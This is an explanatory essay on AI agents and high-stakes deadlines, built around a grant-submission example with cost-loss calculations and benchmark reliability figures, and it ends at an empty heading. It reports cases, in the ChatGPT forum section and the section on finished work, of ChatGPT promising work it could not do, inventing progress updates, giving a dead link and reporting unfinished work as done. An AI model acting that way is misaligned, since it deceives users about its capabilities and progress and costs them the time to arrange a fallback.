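# Warning users before they rely on an AI agent for a high-stakes deadline

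## What a warning about a deadline must tell the user

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on a user's behalf, using tools such as a web browser, files or code. People use agents to book appointments, fill in applications, reconcile invoices and write software, and some of that work has a fixed deadline. Agents fail at it fairly often. The harm from a failure depends largely on when the user learns of it, because most tasks could instead be done by the user, a colleague or someone they hire. A warning about the agent's reliability helps if it arrives while there is still time to use one of these alternatives and gives the user enough information to decide whether to prepare one.

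Suppose that on Monday morning a researcher asks an agent to submit a grant application due on Friday at 17:00. The proposal is finished, but the agent still has to sign in to the funder's portal, fill in its forms, attach the files and submit everything. An administrator in the university's grants office could also do this. The administrator is the *fallback*, another way of meeting the deadline if the agent fails. If the administrator needs at least five hours, noon on Friday is the *last switching time*, the latest moment the fallback can start and still meet the deadline.

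On Wednesday night the agent's session on the portal expires and it cannot sign in again. If it told the researcher on Thursday morning, she or he would have to make an awkward phone call. If the agent instead keeps retrying, or stops without a message, and the researcher first looks at 16:30 on Friday, the application misses the round. The technical fault is the same in both cases, but 16:30 is four and a half hours too late to do anything about it.

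Real funders are about this strict. NIAID's *Don't Derail Your Application*, guidance from the infectious-disease institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), requires applicants to submit even a corrected application before 5 p.m. local time on the due date. NIH's policy on late applications allows for reasons such as the lead researcher's sudden severe illness, but not for problems with the applicant's own computers or internet service, or for fixing errors after the deadline. A stalled agent would presumably count as a problem with the applicant's own computers.

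Users are badly placed to catch a silent failure themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 complaints about agents from Reddit posts into 23 kinds. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another 10.3% were about agents that reported work they had not done, and 4.5% were about agents that stopped early. These figures don't show how often each failure happens, because people chose what to post and coding forums were heavily represented. When 73 experienced users rated the failures, they expected the kinds they judged worse to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated early stopping among the mildest, which seems right for work that a user can simply restart but not for the grant.

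### When preparing the fallback pays

Preparing a fallback costs something even if nobody ends up using it. Write C for that cost, L for the loss from a missed deadline, p for the probability that the agent fails, and r for the probability that the fallback, once prepared, rescues a failure. The user's average expense in each case is:

| | Agent succeeds | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback prepared | C | C + (1 − r)L |
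| No fallback | 0 | L |

Weighting the columns by their probabilities, doing without the fallback costs pL. Preparing it costs C + p(1 − r)L, since the user pays C in any case and still suffers the loss when agent and fallback both fail. Preparing is cheaper when

C + p(1 − r)L < pL.

Taking p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, or

p > C / (rL).

The right-hand side is the user's threshold. Meteorologists have reasoned this way for a century. Anders Ångström published a paper on weather warnings in 1922, and *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) recounts that his early work described users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* sets out the modern form, the cost-loss model, for events such as ice on a road. In that version protection always works,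 so r is 1 and the threshold is C/L. The grant example needs r because a grants administrator may fall ill or meet the same broken portal as the agent.

Suppose reserving the administrator's time costs $600 and missing the round would cost the researcher $20,000. If asked on Monday, the administrator would rescue nine failures in ten. Reserving the time then lowers the researcher's expected cost if the agent's chance of failure is above a threshold of 600 / (0.9 × 20,000), or 3.3%. If the true chance is 10%, the expected cost is $2,000 without the fallback and $800 with it, which includes the $600 fee and a 1% chance of still losing $20,000.

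A researcher who thinks the agent fails one time in a hundred would skip the fallback, because if that were true, preparing would cost $620 on average and not preparing only $200. This is *overreliance*, which means depending on a system where it is wrong or fails more often than the user thinks. Telling that researcher the real failure rate is worth $1,200, even though the agent is no better than before. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, similarly concluded that better communication could make weather forecasts more valuable without any improvement in forecasting skill.

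The same figure becomes less useful as the week goes on. By Thursday evening the administrator may have other work, and one rejected file could use up the remaining time. If r has fallen to 0.3, the threshold has risen to 10%. A researcher who first learns of the 10% risk then gains nothing by preparing, since either course costs $2,000 on average. Preparation therefore stops being worthwhile well before the last switching time, noon on Friday, and the smaller the risk, the earlier it stops. If bad news during the week raises p to 50%, preparing on Thursday evening still saves $2,400 on average, but preparing on Monday at the same p would have saved $8,400.

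The rule also gives the cost of a *false alarm*, a warning of failure on a task that would have succeeded. On Monday's terms, each false alarm costs the researcher $600 for an idle administrator. A failure costs $17,400 more, on average, without preparation than with the administrator ready. The researcher could therefore accept up to 29 false alarms for every real failure caught, as long as the false alarms do not lead people to ignore later warnings.

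Richardson points out that the model assumes a user who is indifferent to risk and wants to minimise average expense over many occasions. Someone whose salary depends on a single grant is not indifferent to risk, and would normally want the fallback at probabilities somewhat below 3.3%.

### A probability and its basis

A failure probability p of 10% is a generous assumption for current agents. *ShellBench* (2026), a test on everyday tasks, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five *harnesses*, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. The model succeeded on an average of 62.5% of tasks on a single try. *EverydayBench* (2026) passes a task only if the overall score is at least 85% and no component of the grade is below 3. Its two best agents passed 54.55% of tasks. Neither test measures grant submission, and strict grading fails some work that a user would accept. But even if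 grant submissions failed only a quarter as often as these tasks, p would be near 10%.

Results also vary a great deal with the set-up and the type of task, so a warning should give the basis of its number. GPT-6 Astra's success rate in *ShellBench* ranged from 55.4% in one harness to 65.3% in another. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of tasks at low effort and 45.45% at maximum effort, and GPT-6 Astra passed 76.92% of tasks that called for a customised document, compared with 49.35% of all tasks. How far the user should trust a claimed success rate of 90% depends on whether it rests on 200 submissions to the same portal in the same harness, on a benchmark of loosely similar jobs, or on the model's own assessment of its work.

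An agent's *success forecast* is the probability it gives that it will complete a task. On Monday, the grant agent might give 90%, which puts p at 10%. An agent's *runtime forecast* is its estimate of how long the task will take, such as "about three hours". Testing whether agents can supply a usable p requires ways of scoring forecasts.

*Calibration* means that an agent's stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, as when an agent gives 95% to a simple web form that goes through and 60% to a portal that locks it out. An agent can have either without the other. For example, if nine in ten of its tasks succeed and it forecasts 90% every time, it is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish tasks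 that will succeed from tasks that will fail.

Four invented tasks are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Task | Success forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a room | 90% | success (1) | 0.01 |
| Submit the grant | 80% | failure (0) | 0.64 |
| File an expense claim | 60% | success (1) | 0.16 |
| Renew a permit | 40% | failure (0) | 0.16 |

- The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 1 or 0, and lower is better. Here it is 0.24, hardly an improvement on the 0.25 that an agent would earn by answering 50% every time.
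- *AUROC* measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random success got a higher forecast than a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The table allows four pairings of a success with a failure, and three are in the right order (the expense claim ranks below the grant), so AUROC is 0.75.
- *Overconfidence* is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, when positive: 67.5% minus 50%, or 17.5 points.
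- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed success rate, taken over groups of similar forecasts. The upper two tasks have an average forecast of 85% and a success rate of 50%; the lower two have 50% and 50%. The gaps are 35 points and zero, so ECE is 17.5 points.

None of these scores measures how much a forecast is worth to a particular person. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred about 2% of the time. The forecasts scored 0.06, close to useless, on a skill score based on the Brier score, but 0.65 on one based on AUROC, where guessing scores zero. Almost all the benefit went to users with low protection costs and large potential losses.

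The grant researcher is such a user, and honest calibration gives them most of the benefit. If an agent always forecasts a 90% chance of success, and does succeed 90% of the time, the researcher will prepare every time. The expected cost is then $800, compared with $2,000 for never preparing. With perfect foresight, the researcher would pay for the administrator only before a real failure, and the expected cost would fall to $260. A middling alarm that catches 80% of failures but also goes off on 20% of successes would have an expected cost of $716, which is $84 less than always preparing.

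### The likeliest ways to fail

If the warning gives only a probability of failure, the researcher knows to prepare something, but not what. If the most likely problem is a request for a sign-in code, keeping a phone switched on may help more than any administrator could.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks on live websites, such as job applications and bookings, and blocked the last request so that nothing was submitted. The models date from 2025 and early 2026 and their success rates are out of date, but the ways they failed are relevant to the grant. Websites' bot defences stopped some runs. GLM-5 hit the 30-minute time limit on 69 of its 153 runs. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page and then did not press the button. Failed runs also involved more activity than successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of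 120 tool calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded, so a user who saw plenty of activity on the screen would have had no reason to think the task was going well.

Some obstacles lie outside the model. *AgentHeal* (2026) includes login walls, multi-factor authentication, expired sessions, exhausted request quotas and server outages. Its outages and quota blocks last for the whole run, so retrying is futile and the agent has to look for a copy of the page elsewhere. That can work when the agent only needs to read the page, but a grant application can be submitted in only one place.

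The warning should have a separate line about the login code. NIH's *Transitioning To and Using Login.gov* explains that signing in to the institutes' grant system takes a password and a phone or other device. Here, the researcher has the phone. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a current product in which the agent keeps working after the user closes the computer but pauses for a sign-in, when the user may have to enter the security code. Pausing is safe, but if the user isn't looking, the application can sit untouched from Wednesday to Friday.

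Published success rates may leave this risk out. Zhang and colleagues, for example, excluded tasks that required a code sent to a phone. An agent relying on such a benchmark would have to account for the missing step. If it succeeds 95% of the time once signed in, and there is an independent 10% chance that nobody supplies the code in time, its chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, and the p in the rule rises from 5% to 14%.

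The portal also runs its own checks. In NIAID's list of the most common validation errors of 2024, faulty or locked PDF files came first with 6,525 cases, followed by attachments that were not PDFs, with 3,656. An application with a blank attachment can still pass every automated check, so applicants get two days to review the result. However, they can replace a defective version only up to the due date. A truthful report of "submitted" therefore leaves time for a repair if it comes on Wednesday, but not if it comes at 16:50 on Friday.

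### A fallback with a time limit, and the next report

NIH advises applicants to have more than one person with authority to submit, so that another can step in. This is a fairly good fallback because it does not share the agent's weak points, whereas a second agent on the same account would meet the same login wall as the first. Someone else with authority to submit cannot help if the portal is down for everybody, though NIH may excuse lateness if its service desk confirms a fault in the federal systems. The value of r therefore depends on how the agent is likely to fail.

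Working out the last switching time requires local knowledge. The noon deadline above was set by counting back five hours from 17:00, but NIAID warns that an applicant's true due date is when the university's business office needs to receive the application. If that office wants everything by Wednesday, noon on Friday is two days too late, and an agent that has read only the funder's page will miss this earlier deadline. Slow systems reduce the available time further, since many applicants use the portal at once. NIAID would ideally like institutions to submit at least a week early, but that date has already passed when the researcher delegates the task on Monday.

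The value of r also depends on whether somebody learns of a failure in time to use the fallback. Suppose the administrator succeeds 95% of the time when called early enough. If the researcher is also 95% sure to hear of trouble early enough, r is about 0.9, as assumed. If the agent sends no reports and the researcher would notice in time in only one case out of three, r is about 0.32 and the threshold is 9.5%. Staying silent on Monday is therefore nearly as harmful as waiting until Thursday evening.

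The warning should state when the next report will come, because an agent that has crashed cannot send another warning. If the user expects a message at noon on Tuesday and none arrives, they will know that something may be wrong. The harness could send the message on schedule even when the model has stalled. The report has to come early enough before the last switching time for the user to read it and decide whether to switch.

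Monday's warning could put all this in a few sentences: "I estimate a 10% chance that this submission will fail, based on 200 earlier submissions to this portal. The most likely causes are a sign-in code that only you can enter or a PDF that the portal rejects. Your grants office could submit instead if it starts by noon on Friday, but it is much more likely to succeed if you ask today. I will report again at noon on Tuesday, whatever the progress." The 200 submissions are invented for this example, and few agents would have such a record. An agent without one should call its estimate a guess.

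### Costs that only the user can judge

The sample warning gives a probability rather than an instruction to prepare, because C and L depend on the user. Richardson insists that nobody can choose a suitable threshold without knowing the user's cost-loss ratio, and *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the US weather agency NOAA, calls access to probabilities "absolutely critical" for the same reason. The ratios Richardson collects from real decisions include 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.03 for drying raisins, which is also the researcher's ratio ($600 to $20,000).

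An applicant with a willing colleague next door might put C at $50, for a threshold of 0.3%. Another, who can send the same proposal to an equally good call next month, might put L at $1,000. The threshold is then 67%, so it makes sense to do nothing at a 10% risk. An agent that doesn't warn the user because it judges 10% to be small has in effect chosen C and L for the user, and it can't know either value.

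The agent can ask the user on Monday what a missed deadline would mean and who else could do the job, which would often be enough. If the user can't put a figure on the loss, the rule can be restated as a ratio. Preparing is worthwhile when L/C exceeds 1/(pr), which is about 11 at p = 10% and r = 0.9. The researcher then only has to judge whether missing the round would be more than eleven times as bad as arranging for the administrator's help. Most people could answer that without naming a sum, though they might not act on the answer.

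## ChatGPT's promises to deliver work later

On 22 October 2024 someone asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for help with the content of a website. Two days later ChatGPT estimated that the work would take 24 to 48 hours. It missed that deadline on 26 October, shared sample text on the 28th and missed another deadline on the 29th. The user posted this timeline in *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, and added that ChatGPT was still promising, several times a day, to deliver within an hour or two. When the user demanded whatever was ready, ChatGPT produced two paragraphs that reworded the user's information. ChatGPT could not work after a reply ended, so it had done nothing between messages.

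The user had ChatGPT compile the timeline, so the exact dates may be unreliable, but other people in the thread describe the same thing. The user who started the thread asked for a fluid dynamics simulation. ChatGPT said it would take 10 to 20 days, gave progress reports and preliminary conclusions, spent another week supposedly double-checking, and after nearly a month replied that it couldn't run the simulation. Another user waited about a month for a radio play and wrote that they would have used their time differently if they had known no result would come. If a grant researcher's Monday request had gone like the website request, the researcher would still have been waiting on the Tuesday after the deadline.

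*Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*, a forum post, reproduces a long conversation with a user who had something like a deadline. The user wanted a picture of a food kiosk redrawn with new branding, to show to the person who would build it. ChatGPT asked whether there was a deadline, and when the user mentioned a meeting, it estimated "a few hours to a day". About 20 hours later it had delivered nothing. The user passed on a suggestion that the system might not be working, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When the user told it to deliver or admit that it couldn't, it mentioned that the user might want to look for another solution, then offered an update in two hours. Only after several more rounds did it write, "I am unable to directly edit and upload images", and recommend hiring a designer. The warning was right and the fallback was sensible, but they came more than a day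 late.

The problem continued after 2024. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes a case from after ChatGPT had gained an Agent mode. An editor at a technology site wanted to turn nine photographs of printed tables, with about 250 entries, into a spreadsheet. ChatGPT mentioned that Google Docs could extract the text, so the editor had a fallback from the start, but it advised against that option and strongly recommended doing the job itself. An hour later it estimated "About 2–3 hours". The next day there was still no spreadsheet, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't work in the background after a reply ended.

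These anecdotes don't show how often ChatGPT makes such promises, because people whose requests went well had little reason to post and nobody counted the conversations in which it made no such promise. They do show how much a false promise can cost. ChatGPT could not finish these jobs in the background, so p, the probability of failure, was 1. Using the grant figures, a researcher who knew that on Monday would reserve the administrator and face an expected cost of $2,600, while one who believed the promise until Friday evening would lose $20,000.

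### Why a chatbot promises to come back

OpenAI (2025) describes how a model takes its turn in a conversation in the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. The model receives the conversation so far as a list of messages and writes the next one. If that message calls a tool, such as a program that runs code, the software adds the tool's output to the list and runs the model again. This continues until the model writes a message marked as the end of its turn, and control goes back to the user. In an ordinary chat, if the model ends its turn with a promise to work overnight, no work happens until the user writes again.

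The reason the model writes such messages is less certain. The most likely explanation is that it learned to do so from text written by people, such as freelancers who say a large request will be ready on Thursday and then do the work. The model can write the same sentence even when it can't work after its turn ends, and unless its training or instructions cover the point, it has no information about what will run after that. One forum member suspected that training on code tools, which can make a user wait for up to 60 seconds, had encouraged the habit. TechRadar attributed it to a built-in tendency to be helpful. Nobody in these accounts tested either idea.

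ChatGPT writes each reply from the conversation so far, including any promises it has made. When a user asks "Is it ready?", ChatGPT's only evidence of progress is its earlier claim to be working on the task, so another progress report is a natural continuation. Another forum member told the website user that they were "roleplaying manager with it" if they weren't using specialised software.

ChatGPT's explanations of its own failures came from the same process as its promises and deserve no more trust. It told the TechRadar editor that asking how long the job would take had "paused the build", although nothing was being built. It gave the radio-play user a long account of a conflict between OpenAI's design team and its other teams. A model with no record of background activity can't look up why there was none, but many people in the threads took replies like these as confessions of lying.

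Some users got results by asking again. In Andrew's thread, *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, one person found that asking "How's it going?" usually got ChatGPT to resume the task, and that reminding it that it couldn't return later also helped. Another tried for two days and got only more promises. Whether asking again works probably depends on the task. Each new message gives the model another turn, which is enough for code or text that fits in one reply, but not for editing a picture when the model has no tool to do so. The TechRadar editor eventually got the tables by having ChatGPT transcribe one page at a time.

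The radio-play user found a different workaround. Because ChatGPT never wrote first, the user sent it a single comma or full stop at regular intervals, and each time it replied with an invented update. Later it supplied a link that looked like a Google Drive address but led nowhere. A scheduled progress report, such as the one at noon on Tuesday, is therefore worth little if it contains only the model's description of its progress. It should include something the researcher can check, such as a draft saved in the funder's portal.

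### When background work became possible

During 2025 the promise started to come true in some products. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can take actions on websites. In September it released GPT-5-Codex, a coding model that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, "can run independently on longer tasks when needed", and in November it added a version for project-scale work. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o, the model in all three forum threads, from ChatGPT. By then the TechRadar editor's complaint no longer applied to Agent mode, though the editor doubted that an agent could read dense scanned tables accurately.

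ChatGPT can now do some work later, which is an improvement but makes any single promise harder to judge. In 2024 a user who knew how ChatGPT worked could dismiss every offer to come back later. One forum member's test was to look at the send button, since ChatGPT was working only while the button showed a stop sign. That test fails for a task scheduled for noon on Tuesday, because ChatGPT won't have started it on Monday afternoon. The model may write "I'll finish this and let you know" both in a mode where it can keep that promise and in one where it can't.

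The grant researcher can ask on Monday what will keep the agent running after its reply, and whether the product shows a list of running or scheduled tasks. An entry in that list is better evidence than the model's assurance, because the software that runs the task creates the entry. A real task can still stop. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *When questioned, ChatGPT explicitly acknowledged that it could not determine why*, reports a recurring ChatGPT task that had run successfully, most recently on 16 October 2026. When the user asked ChatGPT to find the task the next day, its status was "disabled". ChatGPT could not establish when or why the task had been disabled, but it switched the task back on when asked.

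This is one user's report, and its text carries the byline "ChatGPT-6", so the system involved also wrote the account of the fault. The report says the user may have switched the task off by accident, or a software bug, an automatic suspension or a change to the scheduling system may have stopped it, but it has no evidence for choosing among these causes. The user had a good reason to rely on this task because it had worked before, whereas the tasks in the forum cases never ran.

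If something disabled the grant agent's daily check of the portal, the researcher would notice a missing report only if they were expecting one. If the agent had promised to write only when there was a problem, its silence would suggest that nothing was wrong. Hetzscholdt calls for notices when a recurring task stops unexpectedly and for a history of who or what changed its status. For a deadline, the notice matters more than the history, because the researcher can call the administrator without knowing why the check stopped.

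### What OpenAI asks of its models

ChatGPT's behaviour in these cases fell short of rules OpenAI had already set. Under the October 2025 Spec, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should be explicit about this. It should also be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", especially where a reasonable user might find the facts surprising or consequential. The Spec treats withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. It is debatable whether a chatbot "intentionally" makes a false promise, but the requirement to be forthright about capabilities applies either way. The kiosk owner plainly needed to know that ChatGPT could not keep working after its reply ended.

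The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which isn't always how they do behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes it zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. Models fall short of the Spec because training lags behind the text, can't cover every situation and sometimes teaches them the wrong thing.

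OpenAI has since revised the document. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's release notes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger reorganisation around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That gives some support to telling the researcher about a risk and letting them decide whether to call the administrator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples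 have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

The grant is a moderately difficult case, because the agent will probably succeed. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI lists "execution errors" as a main category of risk, meaning that the model understands the task but makes mistakes in carrying it out. Its remedies include expressing uncertainty and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". The rule of thumb is to communicate uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. A 10% risk should influence the researcher, whose threshold is 3.3%, so the agent should mention it on Monday morning.

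By default, OpenAI wants the model to avoid percentages and use phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" unless the user or developer asks for a number. That is reasonable for a question about the population of Paraguay, but a poor fit for deciding whether to pay for a fallback. "This might not work" could mean a 2% chance of failure, in which case the researcher should save the $600, or a 30% chance, in which case they should spend it immediately. The researcher can get a percentage if they think to ask for one.

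OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The ranking suits questions that have an answer now, but it doesn't account for time. An agent that declines to work on the grant on Monday and one that gives up at 16:30 on Friday have both given "no answer", but only the first leaves the administrator time to submit. A 10% warning is also not a mistake just because the submission goes through.

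Before an agent takes on a long task, OpenAI requires agreement on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must pause for approval. The suggested record of the scope has a field for the latest time. Every scope must include a timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent can't complete the task within the scope, it should notify the user.

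If that field gives 17:00 on Friday as the latest time, the agent can obey the rule and still leave the researcher with no fallback. Noon on Friday, the last switching time, would be better, and Thursday morning better still, because the administrator is more likely to be free. The scope rules don't require the agent to work backwards from the fallback. In OpenAI's own example of good behaviour, a business trip to London, the model proposes to "Complete all reservations within 24 hours" and asks for corrections. The example doesn't mention that the model might miss that time, or what the traveller should do if it does.

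The duty to notify also has a gap, because it applies when a task "cannot be completed" within the scope. An agent locked out of the portal on Wednesday night may keep retrying for a day without concluding that. By the cost-loss rule, the researcher needs a warning once the chance of failure is high enough to change their decision, well before failure is certain. The law has had to settle a similar question of timing for insurance brokers who can't obtain cover.

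OpenAI's rules on side effects help with deadlines, even though they are mainly about harm from the agent's actions, such as deleting files or sending emails, and a missed deadline usually comes from inaction. OpenAI asks the model to prepare, before an irreversible step, for the possibility that its plan fails or the system shuts down, for instance by doing a dry run and keeping a clear record of what it has done. For the grant, a dry run on Monday would mean signing in, filling in a page of the form and saving it. If the portal demands a code from the researcher's phone, the problem will come up with four days left. A record of the completed fields would also save the administrator some of the five hours.

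These rules don't all have the same force. The scope and side-effect rules are "root" rules, which neither developers nor users can override. Honesty is a default that takes an explicit instruction to change. Expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, which context alone can override. A company that builds a grant-writing product and tells the model to sound brisk and confident might therefore lose the warning without intending to, while the stop timer stays in place. A cautious developer might conclude that, for deadlines, the warning should be harder to override than the stop timer, or at least as hard. That developer can instruct the model to estimate how likely it is to fail before every task with a fixed deadline.

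No rule for models would have prevented the disabled task, because even an honest model can't send a report if the scheduler stops without notice and doesn't start the model. OpenAI points out that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and the scheduler is part of the product.

### Reports of finished work

Near the end of the kiosk conversation, ChatGPT also made a different kind of claim, that the design was ready. It then wrote "Here is your finalized kiosk design", followed by a list of features but no picture. The user could see at once that the picture was missing, but a grant researcher who reads "submitted" on Wednesday would see nothing wrong and could reasonably tell the administrator that the job is done.

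Such false reports make a fallback much less valuable. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time and reports half of those failures as successes. The administrator could rescue nine in ten of the failures they hear about, but they now hear about only half, so r drops from 0.9 to 0.45. The threshold for preparing doubles to 6.7%, and the expected cost with the administrator on hand rises from $800 to $1,700, compared with $2,000 for never preparing. If a false report sends the administrator away, the researcher loses $20,600, including what they paid for the help.

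The one-half is invented, and the published figures on OpenAI's models can't replace it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested six models on 596 short conversations covering the whole text-only part of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, graded every reply, including its own, five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Newer models also improved on honesty and transparency, so they may well make fewer promises of the 2024 kind, but some of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their training.

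But a compliance rate of 87% doesn't mean that 13% of promises or completion reports are false, because the test covers style and following instructions as well as honesty. Its authors also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they don't reflect how often each situation arises in real use. The test leaves out agentic settings, which OpenAI measures internally with other tests. The complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected are more relevant, but they don't provide a rate either.

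Without a rate, the researcher's best protection is to check outside the conversation whether the portal lists the application as submitted. This takes a few minutes and is worth doing before letting the administrator go.

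## Repeated runs of the same task: how often agents fail

Few agents have a record like the 200 earlier submissions used in Monday's sample warning. The closest substitute is studies in which researchers give agents the same tasks several times and count the failures.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

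Each agent attempted every task five times. The team turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it, so any remaining differences between those models' runs came from sources such as rounding in the servers' arithmetic. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with simulated faults in logins and tools.

From these runs the team scored four qualities:

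- Consistency is how far repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness is how well the success rate holds up under the rewording, the new formats and the faults.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely, and how mildly, an agent breaks rules such as charging the right amount. A language model judged the violations.

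Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average would hide rare but serious violations.

### How the study scores consistency

To measure the outcome part of consistency, the team scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages the scores over tasks. In the grant example p is the share of runs that fail, which gives the same score. The score is 0 when p is 0.5, because success and failure are equally likely. It is 0.8², or 0.64, when p is 0.9, and 1 when every run ends the same way.

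An earlier version of the formula was wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, explains that the formula estimated how much a hypothetical larger set of runs would vary, when the team only wanted to describe the five it had. This inflated the variation by a factor of 5/4 and made the score negative whenever the runs had different outcomes. The software then rounded negative scores up to zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. The corrected formula gives them 0.36 and 0.04.

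An agent can have high outcome consistency even if it usually fails. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of attempts but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails most tasks every time. Another agent succeeds on 79.1% of attempts and has nearly the same consistency, 0.81.

### Succeeding once in five tries, or all five times

Developers sometimes publish the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k tries, known as pass@k. The share that it solves in all k tries is pass^k. If runs fail independently of each other, the two are far apart:

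| Failure rate per run (p) | Consistency | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | over 99.99% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.64 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 99.97% | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 41% | 0.001% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. A department that gave such an agent five grant applications would have a 41% chance of missing at least one deadline. The "at least one" column suits someone who can check each result and keep the best, such as a programmer with good tests. The grant researcher can submit only once, by Friday, so the single-run failure rate matters, and a pass@5 figure would be badly misleading.

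Real runs don't fail independently, since some tasks are too hard for a given agent. The tracker's scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. Its most accurate agent succeeds on 80.0% of attempts and has an outcome consistency of 0.85. After succeeding at a task, this agent fails the next attempt about 6% of the time, compared with about 77% after failing. These estimates come from the consistency score, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed. An average of 0.85 means that p(1 − p) averages (1 − 0.85)/4, or 0.0375. The chance that two of the five runs, picked at random, are a success followed by a failure is 5/4 of that, about 4.7%. Dividing by the 80% of first runs that succeed gives 5.9%. A failure followed by a success is equally likely, so of the 20% of first runs that fail, 15.3 percentage points are followed by another failure,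 which is about 77%.

For the grant, this makes it valuable to rehearse on Monday by having the agent fill in the whole application and stop before the submit button. If the tracker's figures applied here, a clean rehearsal would cut p from 20% to about 6%, while a failed one would raise it to 77% with four days left. Even 6% is above the researcher's threshold of 3.3%, so reserving the administrator would still be worthwhile. By the same figures, the agent would be a poor fallback for itself, because a second attempt would succeed after only about 23% of its failures, compared with 90% for the administrator if asked on Monday.

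These estimates apply to repeated runs under the same conditions. A test run on Monday can't reproduce heavy traffic on a portal on Friday afternoon, or a session that expires on Wednesday night.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. In the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

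The two scales aren't really comparable, though. The team designed its measures to be separate from accuracy, and an agent whose failure rate fell from 90% to 10% on every task would keep the same outcome consistency, 0.64. Someone with one attempt before a deadline would be far better off with the improved agent. So p may have changed even though the reliability scores stayed flat. Those scores do mean that a user still can't assume an agent will repeat a success or handle the same request in different words.

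Unpredictable failures matter most when nobody checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A researcher who delegates a task on Monday and doesn't look again until Friday can't catch the failures the way someone who reviews each draft can.

Predictability improved unevenly. Recent models are better calibrated, especially Claude models. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. The tracker's most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, so its confidence is little help in judging whether this particular application will fail. The best AUROC for any agent is 0.75.

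The team asked for these ratings after each task ended, when a warning would be too late for many deadlines. Finding out whether agents can predict success before they start requires separate tests.

### Failure rates on tasks closer to a user's work

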